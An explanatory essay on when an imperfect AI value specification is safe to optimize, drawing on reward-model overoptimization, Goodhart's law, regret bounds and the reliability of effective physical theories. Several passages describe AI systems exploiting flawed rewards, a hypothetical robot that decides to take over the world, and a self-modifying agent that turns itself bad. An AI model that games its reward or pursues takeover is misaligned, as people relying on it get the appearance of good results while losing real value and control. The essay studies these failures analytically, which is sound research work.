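# When an Approximately Correct Value Specification Is Safe to Optimize

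## What is an approximately correct value specification?

A value specification gives an AI system a standard for judging which actions are better. It can be a formula, a learned scoring model, or a written set of principles. True value is what the specification's makers wanted it to capture, which may be as narrow as one patient's health or as broad as everything people care about. For convenience, researchers usually treat true value as a function that gives each outcome a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. But without a function for true value, we can't say exactly how far a specification falls short of it.

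Most value specifications fall short of the true objective. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) observe that nobody can in practice write a reward that perfectly captures a complex real-world task. They argue that it is often better to think of the reward as a proxy for the true objective than as the objective itself.

*Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a forum post online by August 2017, is an early discussion in AI safety of how an AI with an approximately correct value function might fail. It might fail dramatically, as in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's stock example of a machine that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Or it might fail rather benignly, like an AI that doesn't understand the pleasure of eating. The post's more important example of a benign failure is an AI that has missed some human values but remains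 corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, and deals sensibly with its own uncertainty about what to value. One reader replied that perfection was never possible, because a program that computes a sine has to stop at some decimal place, and some handwritten digits could be a 5 or a 6 even to a human eye. If that is right, the important question is which kinds of approximation a machine can safely pursue.

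### Formulas, reward models and principles

The simplest kind of specification is a reward that a programmer writes by hand. In a standard exercise, an agent crosses a grid of squares towards a goal, and the reward is positive at the goal and negative on the squares along a cliff. Hand-written rewards for language models work similarly. A program earns a point if it passes a set of tests, and a solution to a mathematics problem earns one if its last line matches the known answer. Such checkers are objective but narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the ways AI systems exploit flawed rewards, points out that a checker which checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented justification.

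Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good poem, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The usual statistical form is the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The reward model gives higher scores to whatever went along with approval in the comparisons, including, according to Wang and colleagues, formatting and an authoritative tone. Developers sometimes replace the human judges with another AI model, in which case the scores inherit that model's blind spots.

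The third kind of value specification is a set of written principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the version of October 29, 2026 groups its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses it directly in training, both to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. The ranking turns the text into a signal that an optimizer can use. The text may miss part of true value, and training adds a second gap because the trained system may depart from the text, a possibility that Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges.

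### Two ways to optimize, and a measure of how hard

In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are answers. The base policy is the system's behaviour before anyone optimizes it against the proxy. Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure then selects for behaviour that scores high on the proxy.

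Best-of-n sampling is the easiest such procedure to understand. The base policy produces n answers to the same question, the proxy scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The underlying model doesn't change. When n = 1 there is no selection, and selection gets stronger as n grows. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this method often does as well as much more elaborate ones when improvement in score is compared with how far the policy has moved from the base policy.

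That distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of ln(p/q) over answers drawn from the new policy, where p is an answer's probability under the new policy and q is its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. In a small example from Beirami and colleagues, the base policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the proxy favours the second. Best-of-2 returns the first only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probabilities move from 50/50 to 25/75. The KL divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. However large n becomes, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, which is its value when the policy always gives the favoured answer.

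Researchers had long treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. The formula gives 0.19 for n = 2 and grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, though it is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one.

The other common procedure changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The quantity to maximize is

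average proxy score − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy),

where β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form: it multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the total is one. With β = 1, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With β = 0.25 the factor is about 55. A low β therefore means high pressure, as a large n does. Lambert reports that most systems which learn from human feedback still used a penalty of this type in 2026. It bears hardest on answers that the base policy would almost never have given, and in that region a reward model has usually seen little evidence.

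### The dose of a drug

A hypothetical drug has a true benefit of x − x²/20 at dose x, where the first term is the good it does and the second is the harm from side effects. The specification omits the side effects and gives the benefit as x, so an optimizer always picks the largest dose it can reach. Regret is the true value lost by optimizing the specification instead of the true value. Here, it is the true benefit of the best dose within reach minus the true benefit of the dose chosen.

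| Largest dose within reach | Specified benefit there | True benefit there | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 | 45 |

The specification overstates the drug's benefit by about 5% at dose 1 and by 100% at dose 10. Despite this large error, optimizing it still selects the best dose if the choice is limited to doses up to 10, because the true and specified benefits both rise over that range. Above dose 10, the specified benefit keeps rising while the true benefit falls. The drug does no good at dose 20 and great harm at dose 40.

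So a specification can be safe to optimize even if it predicts badly, and unsafe even if it predicts well. Suppose a second specification gives the true benefit at every dose except 40, where a clerk typed 6 instead of −40. If one prescription in ten thousand is for dose 40, the average error per prescription is less than 0.005, and any test on ordinary records would show almost no error. But an optimizer that can choose any dose up to 40 picks 40, because the listed benefit of 6 is more than the 5 available at dose 10. The regret is 45, the same as under the crude specification.

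Wang and colleagues define a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking. When outcomes are uncertain, however, a reward can rank the individual outcomes correctly and still rank gambles over them incorrectly. Compare a certain dose of 4 with a coin toss between no drug and a dose of 10. The crude specification ranks all three doses correctly, but it gives the certain dose a value of 4 and the toss an average of 5, so it ranks the toss higher. The true values are 3.2 for the certain dose and 2.5 for the toss. The measure of distance between rewards in Karwowski and colleagues avoids this problem because it is zero only if two rewards put all policies, including gambles, in the same order.

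The drug also illustrates Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about statistical regularities that collapse when people try to use them for control, and the popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams, which track knowledge fairly well until students want high marks enough to cheat. Applied to optimization, the law predicts that true benefit will rise and then fall. As the largest available dose increases from zero, the drug's true benefit rises to 5 and then falls.

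This tendency has many exceptions. When Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with imperfect proxies in thousands of small simulated environments, true reward fell with further optimization in 19.3% of the experiments. Those experiments don't establish how often this would happen with a rich specification and a very capable optimizer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that a proxy with a modest amount of information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. The drug example has the same structure, with the reachable dose corresponding to the agent's capability.

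### Three meanings of "approximately correct"

People who call a specification approximately correct may be making any of three claims, and the claims differ in what they promise an optimizer.

A specification can be approximately correct in the sense that its uniform error is small. Uniform error is the largest gap between the proxy and the true value over all reachable outcomes. For the crude drug specification, the gap at dose x is x²/20, so the uniform error is 0.05 if doses stop at 1 and 80 if they stop at 40. Whether the uniform error is small therefore depends on the available options as well as the specification, and a specification that meets this standard can stop meeting it when a system gains new abilities.

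A weaker claim is that the error is small on average over familiar cases. Ordinary testing can support this claim, but the clerk's typing error showed that it may be worth little. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The base policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy includes a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy therefore correctly ranks the two answers that make up 98% of the policy's output. Best-of-n raises average acceptability from 0.74 to a peak of 0.84 at n = 4, because it selects the second answer less often. As n grows further, the third answer appears among the draws more often, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. By n = 19 the average is below its starting point, and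 at n = 100 it is 0.47.

*Risks from Approximate Value Learning* raises a similar worry about time. A towel-folding robot might have learned its task well, except that in each second there is a one in a hundred million chance that it decides to take over the world. It would have a nearly three in four chance of passing a year of safety tests and going on sale, yet the expected wait for the disaster is about three years. The figures are invented, and a constant chance per second is a crude model of how a learned value goes wrong. But the same problem arises whenever the expected wait for a failure is longer than the tests, and thousands of robots running at once would accumulate a hundred million seconds of operation within hours.

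The remaining claim is that the specification is accurate within a stated domain, with no guarantee outside it. Engineers trust physical theories on the same basis. An effective theory is accurate within a limited domain, and physicists know or expect that it fails outside it. The drug specification would then read "benefit equals dose, to within about 5%, for doses up to 1". Someone who only needs to rank certain doses could extend the limit to 10, so the domain of validity depends on the use as well as the formula. Stating the domain requires knowledge of the side effects, or at least of the dose at which they begin to matter, and the crude specification omits side effects entirely.

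## How can physical theories be false and still reliable?

Engineers rely on theories they know to be false. Newton's law of gravitation leaves out what Einstein later added, but it is accurate enough to plan a spacecraft's flight. The standard equations of fluid flow treat water as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules. These omissions do little harm where people use the theories, just as the crude drug specification's omission of side effects does little harm at low doses. Unlike with the drug specification, though, physicists can often say where the omissions start to matter.

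### Approximations and idealizations

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes approximations from idealizations, which scientists often call by the same name. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the system being studied.

Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. Its speed after time t is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. As a series, this is gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …. When k is small and the fall has just begun, the first term gives nearly all of the speed, so "speed equals gt" is a good approximation. The formula is exactly true of a body that falls in a vacuum. Someone who reasons about the vacuum case and applies the results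 to the real body is using an idealization. Similarly, "benefit equals dose" describes the real drug inexactly but is exactly true of an imaginary drug without side effects.

An idealization gives us more to reason with than an approximation does, because it introduces an imaginary system with further properties. It is also riskier, because the real system may not share those properties. For example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we study how blocks stack, but not when we ask whether they float.

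The risk is greatest when scientists reach the imaginary system by letting some quantity go to infinity. If we stretch a ball of radius 1 into a capsule, which is a cylinder with round caps, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2 as the capsule gets longer. An infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it is a safe stand-in for a long capsule. If we instead stretch the ball into an ellipsoid, shaped like a rugby ball, its shape also approaches the infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, because an ellipsoid keeps tapering however long it is. Using the cylinder as a stand-in for a long ellipsoid would give a ratio about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer wouldn't remove the error. The value 2.36 is therefore an excellent approximation for a long ellipsoid, even though the infinite cylinder is a poor idealization of it.

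Physicists face the same problem in statistical mechanics, which explains heat and pressure by the motions of many particles. They often treat a gas or a crystal as if it had infinitely many particles. Norton shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start to move spontaneously, which violates the conservation of energy, although no finite chain can do this. Physicists can avoid this problem by calculating only what happens as finite systems get larger. So a model that gives good answers to one question may give absurd answers to another.

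### Laws that hold within a domain

Baron, Le Bihan and Read, in *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, define an effective law as a regularity that holds in one specified domain and breaks down in another. A domain is a set of conditions, such as weak gravity and speeds far below that of light. An effective theory is one that captures such laws exactly or very closely. Baron and colleagues intend the definition to apply to every science, including biology, and one could ask whether moral theories fit it too.

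They rejected the simpler idea that a good theory is roughly true everywhere, because Newton's theory of gravitation is a counterexample. It fails in most of the situations that relativity covers, so it isn't roughly true of gravity in general. But it is extremely accurate for most purposes in the solar system, and relativity didn't change that.

Baron and colleagues argue that a theory's domain of validity is the set of circumstances in which it fits the evidence, so scientists can identify the domain from that evidence without a successor theory. Scientists can be confident about a domain if the theory has succeeded widely there, many attempts to find violations have failed, and no well-supported principle from elsewhere implies a violation. This is their reply to the objection that people learn a theory's domain only in hindsight, and that perhaps nobody knew where Newton's theory held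 until Einstein replaced it.

The reply is right about cases that scientists have already examined, but it helps less with new ones. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. They didn't know which feature of Mercury's situation was responsible, and some of them searched for an unseen planet. Relativity later explained the difference by the strength of the Sun's gravity at Mercury's distance. To judge a new case, people need to know what the boundary depends on as well as which past cases fell inside it.

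### Theories that contain their own limits

Some theories carry information about where they will fail. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, shows how this works with Newton's law, which gives a body's acceleration towards a mass m at distance r as Gm/r², where G is a constant. Suppose a physicist suspects that the law fails at short distances but has no idea what should replace it. The physicist can multiply it by a series of corrections:

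acceleration = (Gm/r²) × (1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + a₃(r₀/r)³ + …).

Experiments determine the length r₀ and the first few coefficients. When r is much larger than r₀, the corrections are tiny, and each is much smaller than the one before. As r approaches r₀, they all become comparable in size, and the physicist would have to measure infinitely many coefficients to predict anything. The extended law therefore stops being useful near r₀, and physicists can estimate r₀ from measurements made at much larger distances. Relativity later identified r₀ as the Schwarzschild radius, the size to which a body must shrink to become a black hole. For the Sun it is about 3 kilometres, and the Earth orbits at 150 million kilometres, so r₀/r is about 0.00000002.

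Rivat calls a theory's limits intrinsic when they appear in its mathematics, as terms that grow as the theory approaches the conditions where it fails. Newton's original law has only extrinsic limits, because it contains no length at which it should fail, and only a conflict with observation can reveal one. Rivat adds that a proviso stated at the start of a theory, such as "for speeds much below that of light", doesn't make its limits intrinsic.

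Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that philosophers were wrong to dismiss the effective theories of particle physics as unfit to describe the world. Rivat credits Williams, among others, with the idea that the mathematics of an effective theory contains signs of the theory's breakdown. But Rivat complains that philosophers seldom explain whether "breakdown" means that a theory gives nonsense or merely becomes inaccurate.

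To estimate a theory's intrinsic limiting scale from measurements, physicists usually have to assume that the theory's unknown coefficients are roughly 1. If a coefficient is much larger or smaller, the estimate will be wrong.

### Why ignorance of fine detail can be harmless

A theory with corrections like these is useful only if what happens at very short distances has little effect at long ones. Physicists call this separation of scales. Weingarten (2026), in *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding*, describes it as the assumption behind every effective field theory, the type of effective theory that physicists use for particles and forces. Physicists assume that some energy Λ separates the physics that matters to a process from the physics that doesn't. High energies correspond to short distances, so the physics above Λ is fine detail.

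The unknown detail can then affect predictions in two ways. Part of it changes the values of the theory's constants, such as the mass of a particle. This does no harm, because physicists measure those values anyway. The rest appears as extra terms that shrink with some power of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process. If E is a hundredth of Λ and the largest extra term is proportional to the square of E/Λ, the error is about one part in ten thousand. Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that, in a broad class of theories, heavy particles affect low-energy predictions only in these two ways.

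Water is a more familiar example. Its molecules attract and repel one another in complicated ways, but these interactions affect the design of a water pipe almost entirely through two numbers, the water's density and viscosity. Engineers could measure both long before anyone understood the molecules.

An omission from a value specification would be harmless in the same way if its effect shrank steadily as conditions became milder. The drug's side effects do this, but the clerk's typing error at dose 40 doesn't, because it has no effect at dose 39.

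### The pendulum

For small swings, a pendulum of length L takes about 2π√(L/g) to swing back and forth. To derive this formula, physicists replace sin θ with θ in the equation of motion, where θ is the angle from the vertical in radians. The two are equal only at zero, but for small angles the difference is very small, about θ³/6. Without the replacement, the period is longer by a fraction θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …, where θ₀ is the widest angle of the swing.

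| Widest angle from the vertical | Error estimate from θ²/16 alone | Actual excess over the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 20° | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 45° | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 90° | 15% | 18% |
| 150° | 43% | 76% |

A clockmaker can therefore work out the size of the formula's error before building anything. The intended use doesn't change that size, but it determines whether the error is acceptable. At 20°, the error amounts to 11 minutes a day, which is fine for a classroom demonstration but too much for a clock unless its maker corrects for it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, make this point about acceptable error for the same replacement of sin θ in astronomy, where the error is negligible at tiny angles but too large for the most refined measurements at somewhat larger ones.

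The simple formula gives the same period for every angle, even 180°, where a perfect pendulum would balance upside down and never swing back, so the formula alone can't show when a swing is too wide. The error estimate comes from the fuller equation, which also leaves out air resistance and friction at the pivot, so the estimate doesn't cover errors from those.

### Fermi's theory of the weak force

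In the 1930s Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of the weak force, which causes a kind of radioactivity called beta decay. In his theory, four particles interact at a single point. According to the modern theory, they interact by exchanging a heavy particle, the W boson, whose mass is about 80 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV.) Leaving out the W boson makes almost no difference at low energies, because the relative error at energy E is roughly (E/80 GeV)². In the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron with a mass of 0.1 GeV, the error is about one part in a million.

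Fermi's theory does contain a sign of where it fails. The calculated rate of collisions rises with the square of the energy until the theory gives probabilities greater than one. A standard calculation puts this limit at a collision energy of about 600 GeV for a muon neutrino and an electron that collide and become a muon and an electron neutrino.

The theory is badly wrong long before that, while its answers still look like valid probabilities. In this reaction, the exchange of a W boson lowers the rate by a factor of 1 + (E/80 GeV)². Fermi's theory therefore gives twice the correct rate at 80 GeV, ten times at 240 GeV, and more than fifty times at the energy where its probabilities become impossible.

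The signal comes late because the W boson acts rather weakly on other particles. Fermi's theory has a single constant, about 0.0000117 per GeV², which combines the boson's mass with how strongly it acts, so a light boson that acts weakly and a heavy one that acts strongly could give the same value. A physicist who guessed that the constant times the square of the unknown mass was about 1 would have expected a mass near 290 GeV. The actual product is 0.075. Rivat notes that the energy at which an effective theory breaks down need not be the energy at which new physics begins, and here the two differ by a factor of more than seven. A breakdown signal shows that a theory has failed by a certain energy, but the failure may have started at a much lower one.

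### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that is assumed to be continuous at every scale. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents proved in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In the full proof, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex forms whose core narrows as it spins faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the core shrinks like √τ and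 its speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ. The energy stays finite because the fast region becomes so small.

The force is smooth throughout, so it doesn't introduce the infinite speeds directly. But the proof depends on a force that fits this particular flow, so the force might still be responsible for them. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported proofs that need no outside force, both for the Navier–Stokes equations and for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The equations can therefore produce infinite speeds on their own.

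No real fluid can reach infinite speed. OpenAI describes infinite speed as the point where the continuous model breaks down and one would have to follow each particle instead. The equations would become inaccurate for a real fluid sooner, while its speed was still finite. They are accurate only if the flow varies over distances much longer than the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, which is about 70 nanometres in ordinary air. Engineers divide the mean free path by the size of the flow to get the Knudsen number, and they trust the equations when it is small.

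A rough calculation suggests that the equations would stop describing air while the vortex was still slower than an airliner. In OpenAI's vortex, the radius multiplied by the speed stays close to a fixed multiple of the viscosity. The proof doesn't give the multiple, but if it were about 1, the core of such a vortex in air would have a speed of some 200 metres per second when its radius reached 70 nanometres, and the equations would already have failed by then. They contain no molecular length, so this limit can't be derived from them, which makes it extrinsic in Rivat's terms.

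Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the singularities have no immediate practical consequences. A wing one metre wide is more than ten million times larger than the mean free path, so aircraft designers have no reason to go near the region where the equations fail. But someone who searched all the solutions for the fastest possible flow would end up in that region.

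### How to check a model without a complete theory

In each of these cases, a fuller theory shows what the simpler one left out. People who rely on a current theory often have no fuller one to compare it with, and philosophers of science disagree about what they should do instead.

According to an account that Luo and Chua trace to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, scientists justify an idealized model by de-idealizing it, which means removing its false assumptions or adding back what it left out. Angela Potochnik objects that scientists rarely do this, and that they keep some idealizations permanently and make little effort to control their influence. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that the account assumes scientists start with the full complexity of the world and simplify it. They argue that scientists often start with a simple model and add to it, so there is no simplification to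 reverse.

Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a complete description of the world, but they answer that checking a model requires only a more realistic description, which can itself contain idealizations.

Physicists can sometimes find where a false theory is reliable by comparing it with a more general model in the same family. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, adds a constant a to account for the attraction and a constant b to account for the space. It becomes the ideal gas law when both are zero, so physicists can calculate how much the false assumptions matter. For nitrogen at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, each correction is about 0.2%. The van der Waals equation is also inaccurate,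 but it is good enough to show that the ideal gas law works best at low pressure and high temperature.

When no such family is available, physicists can compare models of different kinds. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, places where gravity becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry was producing the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then used different mathematics to prove that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Their theorems assumed that gravity had already trapped light within some region, and later work showed how such regions can form. The evidence came from finding a closely related feature in models that didn't assume symmetry, rather than from gradually removing the symmetry from the original models.

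The remaining method is to compare a model with measurements repeatedly as physicists refine it. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, but the mathematician Alexis Clairaut removed the discrepancy by carrying the same calculation one step further. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, in which the electron orbits the nucleus like a planet, initially matched a measured constant of hydrogen's spectrum to three figures. But new experiments produced discrepancies that no refinement could remove, and physicists were giving up the model before they had a better one.

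A single comparison can be weak evidence. The Ising model represents a material as a grid of sites, each in one of two states, and physicists in the 1960s used it to describe a gas close to the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. For one number that describes how the gas behaves there, older models gave 3, the Ising model gave 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer. Confidence in it became justified as better calculations and experiments narrowed the gap.

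Luo and Chua take all their examples from physics, so the examples show that Potochnik's description doesn't fit all of science but leave open how well it fits the rest. Their last method also requires a target that people can measure without relying on the model, and true value is much harder to measure that way than the Moon's orbit, which is easy.

### Four conditions for trust

Four things make an approximate theory trustworthy. A domain parameter is a measurable quantity whose size shows whether the theory applies. An error estimate gives the theory's likely error at a given value of that parameter. A breakdown signal is an impossible result, such as a probability above one, that shows the theory is being used outside its domain. An independent check compares the theory with something that doesn't share its assumptions.

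| | Pendulum formula | Fermi's theory | Navier–Stokes equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain parameter | Widest angle of swing | Energy divided by the W boson's mass | Mean free path divided by the size of the flow |
| Error estimate | About θ²/16 | About the square of the ratio | Corrections that grow with the ratio |
| Breakdown signal | None | Probabilities above one, near 600 GeV | Infinite speed |
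| Independent check | Timing a real pendulum | Collisions that produce W bosons | Experiments, and simulations of molecules |

The breakdown signal is the least dependable of the four. The pendulum formula has no such signal and doesn't need one, because anybody can measure the angle and calculate the error. Someone who trusted Fermi's theory until the signal appeared would have accepted a rate fifty times too high.

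An error estimate is more useful, but it covers only the omissions its maker knew about, so an independent check matters even when the estimate looks good. For example, timing a pendulum with a stopwatch captures the effect of air resistance whether or not the equation includes it.

No one can check every case, however. A few checks support conclusions about the cases between them only if the error changes smoothly with the domain parameter. The error does change smoothly in these three theories, within their domains, but not in the clerk's table of drug benefits.

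The crude drug specification has smooth errors, and the dose is an obvious candidate for a domain parameter because anyone can read it off the label. But the specification comes with no error estimate and never gives an impossible result, so only checking patients would reveal where it fails.

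## Is it safe to optimize a specification whose error is small everywhere?

Developers rarely have an error estimate like the clockmaker's for a value specification. If they had one that covered every outcome an AI system could bring about, optimizing the specification would be provably safe in a precise sense.

Let the proxy and the true value differ by at most ε for every outcome within reach. Call the outcome with the highest proxy score A, and the outcome with the highest true value B. Then

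true(A) ≥ proxy(A) − ε ≥ proxy(B) − ε ≥ true(B) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the fact that A has the highest proxy score. Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. For example, if B is worth 0.72, A is worth 0.70, and the proxy scores both at 0.71, then ε is 0.01 and an optimizer that picks A loses 0.02.

This argument holds regardless of how many outcomes there are or how hard the system searches them. It also covers gambles, because an average of errors no larger than ε is no larger than ε. True value can still fall while the proxy score rises, as Goodhart's law describes, but by no more than 2ε.

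The regret is often smaller than the bound. With doses up to 10, the crude drug specification has a uniform error of 5, so the bound is 10, but the regret is zero. The regret can't exceed the amount by which the proxy overrates A minus the amount by which it overrates B, so a proxy that overrates everything equally causes no regret.

### Decisions over time

Many AI systems make long series of decisions, and small errors could build up along the way. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculated how much an agent can lose this way. Their agent receives a value between 0 and 1 at every step. A value that arrives t steps later counts γ^t as much, where γ is below 1. The most the agent can collect is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99.

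If the proxy's error is at most ε at each step, its error on a whole policy is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). The argument above then applies to policies instead of outcomes, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is tight by describing an agent with two actions. One is truly worth 1 at every step and the other 1 − 2ε, but the proxy scores both at 1 − ε, so the agent has no reason to choose the better action. If it always takes the worse one, it collects 98 instead of 100. The loss is small compared with 100, but 98 is also the lowest total the agent could have collected.

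Random errors don't necessarily cancel out over many steps, because an agent that chooses by the proxy tends to pick actions that the proxy overrates. In an example where each error is +ε or −ε at random, Tětek and colleagues find an expected loss of a quarter of the maximum, or 0.5 out of 100.

The guarantee doesn't cover errors about the world, which can do much more damage. Suppose the specification is perfect, but the agent's predictions about what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01 in probability. The corresponding bound on the loss is 99.5 out of 100. In one constructed example, the agent loses about two-thirds of the total because a single failure ends all future value and the agent can't distinguish a safe action from one that fails 2% of the time.

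The guarantee also assumes that the agent optimizes its proxy perfectly. An agent that falls slightly short and can rewrite itself may get worse over time. It discounts the future, so it gives little weight to a distant disaster and may rewrite itself into an agent that will behave badly later. If it starts within 0.01 of the best possible total and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the worst-case guarantee no longer rules anything out after roughly 900 steps. A perfect optimizer with a slightly wrong specification doesn't deteriorate like this.

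### Average error and uniform error

The 2ε guarantee requires a bound on the uniform error, and training doesn't provide one. Tests on sampled answers can at best estimate a reward model's average error. Even that is hard to measure, because people report which answer they prefer and not the true value of each answer.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that testing a reward on samples shows it is accurate for cases like those sampled, but optimization then changes the cases. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains overoptimization in the same way. The reward model learns from the answers of an early policy, then scores the answers of a policy that moves further and further from that early policy.

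Here is an example of how large the difference can be. Suppose the base policy gives an answer worth 0.9 in all but one case in 10,000. The exception is worthless, but the proxy scores it at 1. The proxy is exactly right about every other answer. Its root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is therefore 0.01. If 0.01 were the uniform error, best-of-n sampling could never lose more than 0.02. In fact it can lose everything:

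| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the worthless answer appears and wins | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.90 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem in general and found that regret under best-of-n has two parts. One is the risk that no good answer turns up, which shrinks as n grows. The other comes from errors in the proxy and can grow in proportion to √n times the root-mean-square error. They also constructed cases in which regret grows about that fast. They note that a developer may be unable to tell at what n further sampling starts to do harm, especially for an individual prompt.

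Average and uniform error are the two ends of a scale. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure with an adjustable setting k:

(1/k) × ln(average of e^(k × error²)).

This measure approaches the ordinary mean squared error as k approaches zero, and the square of the largest error as k grows without limit. For the proxy in the table, it rises from 0.0001 in the limit of small k to 0.12 at k = 10, 0.54 at k = 20, and 1 in the limit of large k. The same proxy can therefore look nearly perfect or as bad as possible, depending on how much weight the measure gives to rare errors.

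How much a small average error can mislead depends on how far the policy has moved from the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved that a policy's average proxy score differs from its average true value by at most

coverage factor × root-mean-square error on the training data.

We compute the coverage factor by taking the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability in the training data, averaging the squares of these ratios over the training data, and taking the square root. The factor is 1 if the new policy gives every answer with the same probability as in the training data. A policy that always gives the worthless answer in the example raises that answer's probability 10,000-fold, so the factor is 100. The bound is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is exactly how much the proxy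 overrates this policy. If the new policy can give an answer that had no chance of appearing in the training data, the theorem gives no bound.

A better way of selecting answers can reduce this problem but can't remove it. Huang and colleagues proved that for every selection method there are cases where regret is at least a quarter of the root-mean-square error times the coverage factor of the good policy one hopes to match. The result holds for coverage factors of 4 or more.

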